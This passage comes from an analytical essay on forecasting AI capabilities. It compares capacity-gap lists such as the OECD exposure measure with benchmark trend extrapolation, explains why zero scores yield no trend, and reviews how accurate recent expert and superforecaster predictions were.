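Aguirre warned that the capacities are not independent, since an increase in one usually comes with increases in others. That makes 14% too pessimistic a reading of his table, but it isn't enough to choose among the higher figures. Scores on two capacities can rise together for years because developers keep improving the same models, even though each capacity will eventually need its own invention. The general factor found in benchmark scores has the same limitation, because it describes how models differ and not what closing the remaining gaps requires.

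Scaling alone is much less likely to close all the gaps. The gaps in learning and memory, agency, and embodied intelligence each have only a 5% chance of closing that way, so the chance for the whole list is at most 5%. If the gaps were independent, it would be less than one in three billion. That number is not a credible forecast, but it shows how multiplying a long list of guesses can produce an extremely small probability.

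The calculation also does not include time. A new technique could take six months or 20 years, and Aguirre pointed out that companies were spending several times what the Apollo programme had cost. A forecaster who wants a date has to estimate how long an invention would take, as Khoja and Hiscott did informally with their sizes of advance.

### The OECD's exposure measure

*The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) returns to Frey and Osborne's question about jobs but replaces their list of bottlenecks with a scale for each capacity. It compares AI's levels on the OECD's nine indicators with what each occupation requires, and combines the differences into an AI Capability Gap index. A low gap means current AI is close to meeting the occupation's requirements. The measure is intended to help assess effects on work, skills and education over the next five to ten years, but it doesn't predict when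 any given gap will close.

AI came closest to occupations involving routine information processing, administrative work and tasks that people can reduce to explicit rules. It was furthest from those that need contextual judgement, interpersonal understanding, complex decisions and responsibility. Responsibility is an odd item in this list because, although better AI might make better decisions, whether a hospital or court lets a machine take responsibility for them is a legal and social question. The OECD accepts that the actual effects will depend on adoption, regulation and social choice.

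The measure presumably still uses ratings from November 2024, and their age is a problem. An invented index, simpler than the OECD's, can illustrate this. It measures a job's gap by adding up the levels by which AI falls short of the job's requirements in language, problem solving and social interaction, where the 2024 ratings were 3, 2 and 2. A clerical job that requires 3, 2 and 2 has a gap of 0, and an advisory job that requires 4, 4 and 3 has a gap of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. If AI's problem solving has since risen to level 4, the advisory job's gap falls to 2 and the clerical job's stays at 0. Out-of-date ratings would therefore make the advisory job look safer than it is but would not affect the result for the clerical job.

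Events since 2024 support part of the ranking. The research agents described earlier did the engineering but showed poor judgement, which fits the OECD's finding. The persuasion results fit it less well, at least for jobs where interpersonal work mostly means changing people's minds.

### Why a score of zero gives no trend

A forecaster with two different scores for a capacity can extend a line through them, as Khoja and Hiscott could for spatial reasoning. But GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage, so a line through their scores stays at zero and implies that the gap will never close, which hardly anyone believes.

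Working with growth rates doesn't help. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, points out that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. If a score doubles every d months, then after t months it is

score = starting score × 2^(t/d)

With a starting score of 1%, the formula gives a date for reaching 50%. With a starting score of zero, it gives zero forever.

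Systems that score zero on a test can also differ greatly. Suppose one model has a 3% chance of answering each question correctly and another has a 0.01% chance. On a test of 20 questions, the better model has a 54% chance of getting everything wrong, and the worse one almost certainly will. Suppose both then improve along an S-shaped curve, with the log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), rising by 1 every three months. The better model will reach 50% in about 10 months and the worse one in about 28, even though both may have scored zero at the start.

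GPT-4 scored zero on four abilities, and GPT-5 improved on all of them except storage. No one could have predicted from the zeros alone which three would improve.

When a model scores zero on a test, an easier test can sometimes give a usable score. For storage, a tester could measure how much a model retains after an hour, a day and a week, and see which of those scores is changing. Without such a series, the forecaster has to judge how promising the research looks. Khoja and Hiscott did so partly from the attention that company leaders were giving to memory.

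### Forecasts from trends and experts

In October 2026, Todd scored about 18 months of AI forecasts. He had published some of them himself, including formal ones for a forecasting panel he joined in August 2025. The others came from AI researchers, company leaders, the public, and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
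|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
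| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. If they said something would happen in six months, it tended to take six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid progress, was one of the most accurate forecasts, with events moving 70% to 90% as fast as it described. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, where most correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on output or employment.

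The last row of the table is the closest to a forecast from a list of capacities, because the researchers had to say when a particular ability would arrive. More than 1,000 of them answered the survey in December 2024, and their median was wrong by about 28 years. McKinsey's estimate for language was off by a similar amount, according to its own later assessment. Experts can evidently make such mistakes without a taxonomy. Todd's own estimate was a 7% chance by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, which itself assumes that these are separate capacities.

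Extending a trend requires judgement too. In early 2025, it wasn't clear whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, and Todd often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, and his forecasts improved once he corrected for that and for how logarithmic progress works.

Sometimes the available trend points the wrong way. In the four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, the AI forecasting team in Wilson's results scored −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.03 against the professionals. Extending a straight line through those scores gives about −30 or worse for spring 2026, but the actual score was −1.25. The series is noisy because the questions changed from season to season, but a forecaster would have had no other scores to use.

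These forecasts are not a fair test of trends against lists. McKinsey was looking decades ahead from 2017, before the transformer existed, while Todd's panel was mostly looking a year or two ahead from 2025. Someone extending trends in 2017 would have needed a benchmark for general language ability, and the ones in use then soon became too easy. Forecasts of benchmark scores are also easier to check, because the scores are definite, whereas McKinsey can revise its date for a capacity such as creativity without anyone being able to say when AI reached it.

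AI progress also sped up during the months that Todd scored, which favoured the forecasters who expected the most progress. In a slow period, the same people might have come last. His questions were mostly about software, mathematics and money. None of the forecasts in the table concerns robots, although the older lists have the most open gaps in physical work. Forecasters who extended the recent trends in software to robotics might have been much too optimistic.

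A fair test would have people forecast the same question on the same day using both methods, the list of capacities and the trend line. Khoja's forecast nearly allows this comparison. A straight line through the AGI scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5 reaches 95% in about September 2028, and Khoja's even-odds date is the end of that year. These dates are so close that a model reaching 95% in late 2028 wouldn't favour either method. A stall near 90% because storage was still at zero would distinguish the methods, since only the list gives forecasters a reason to watch for it.
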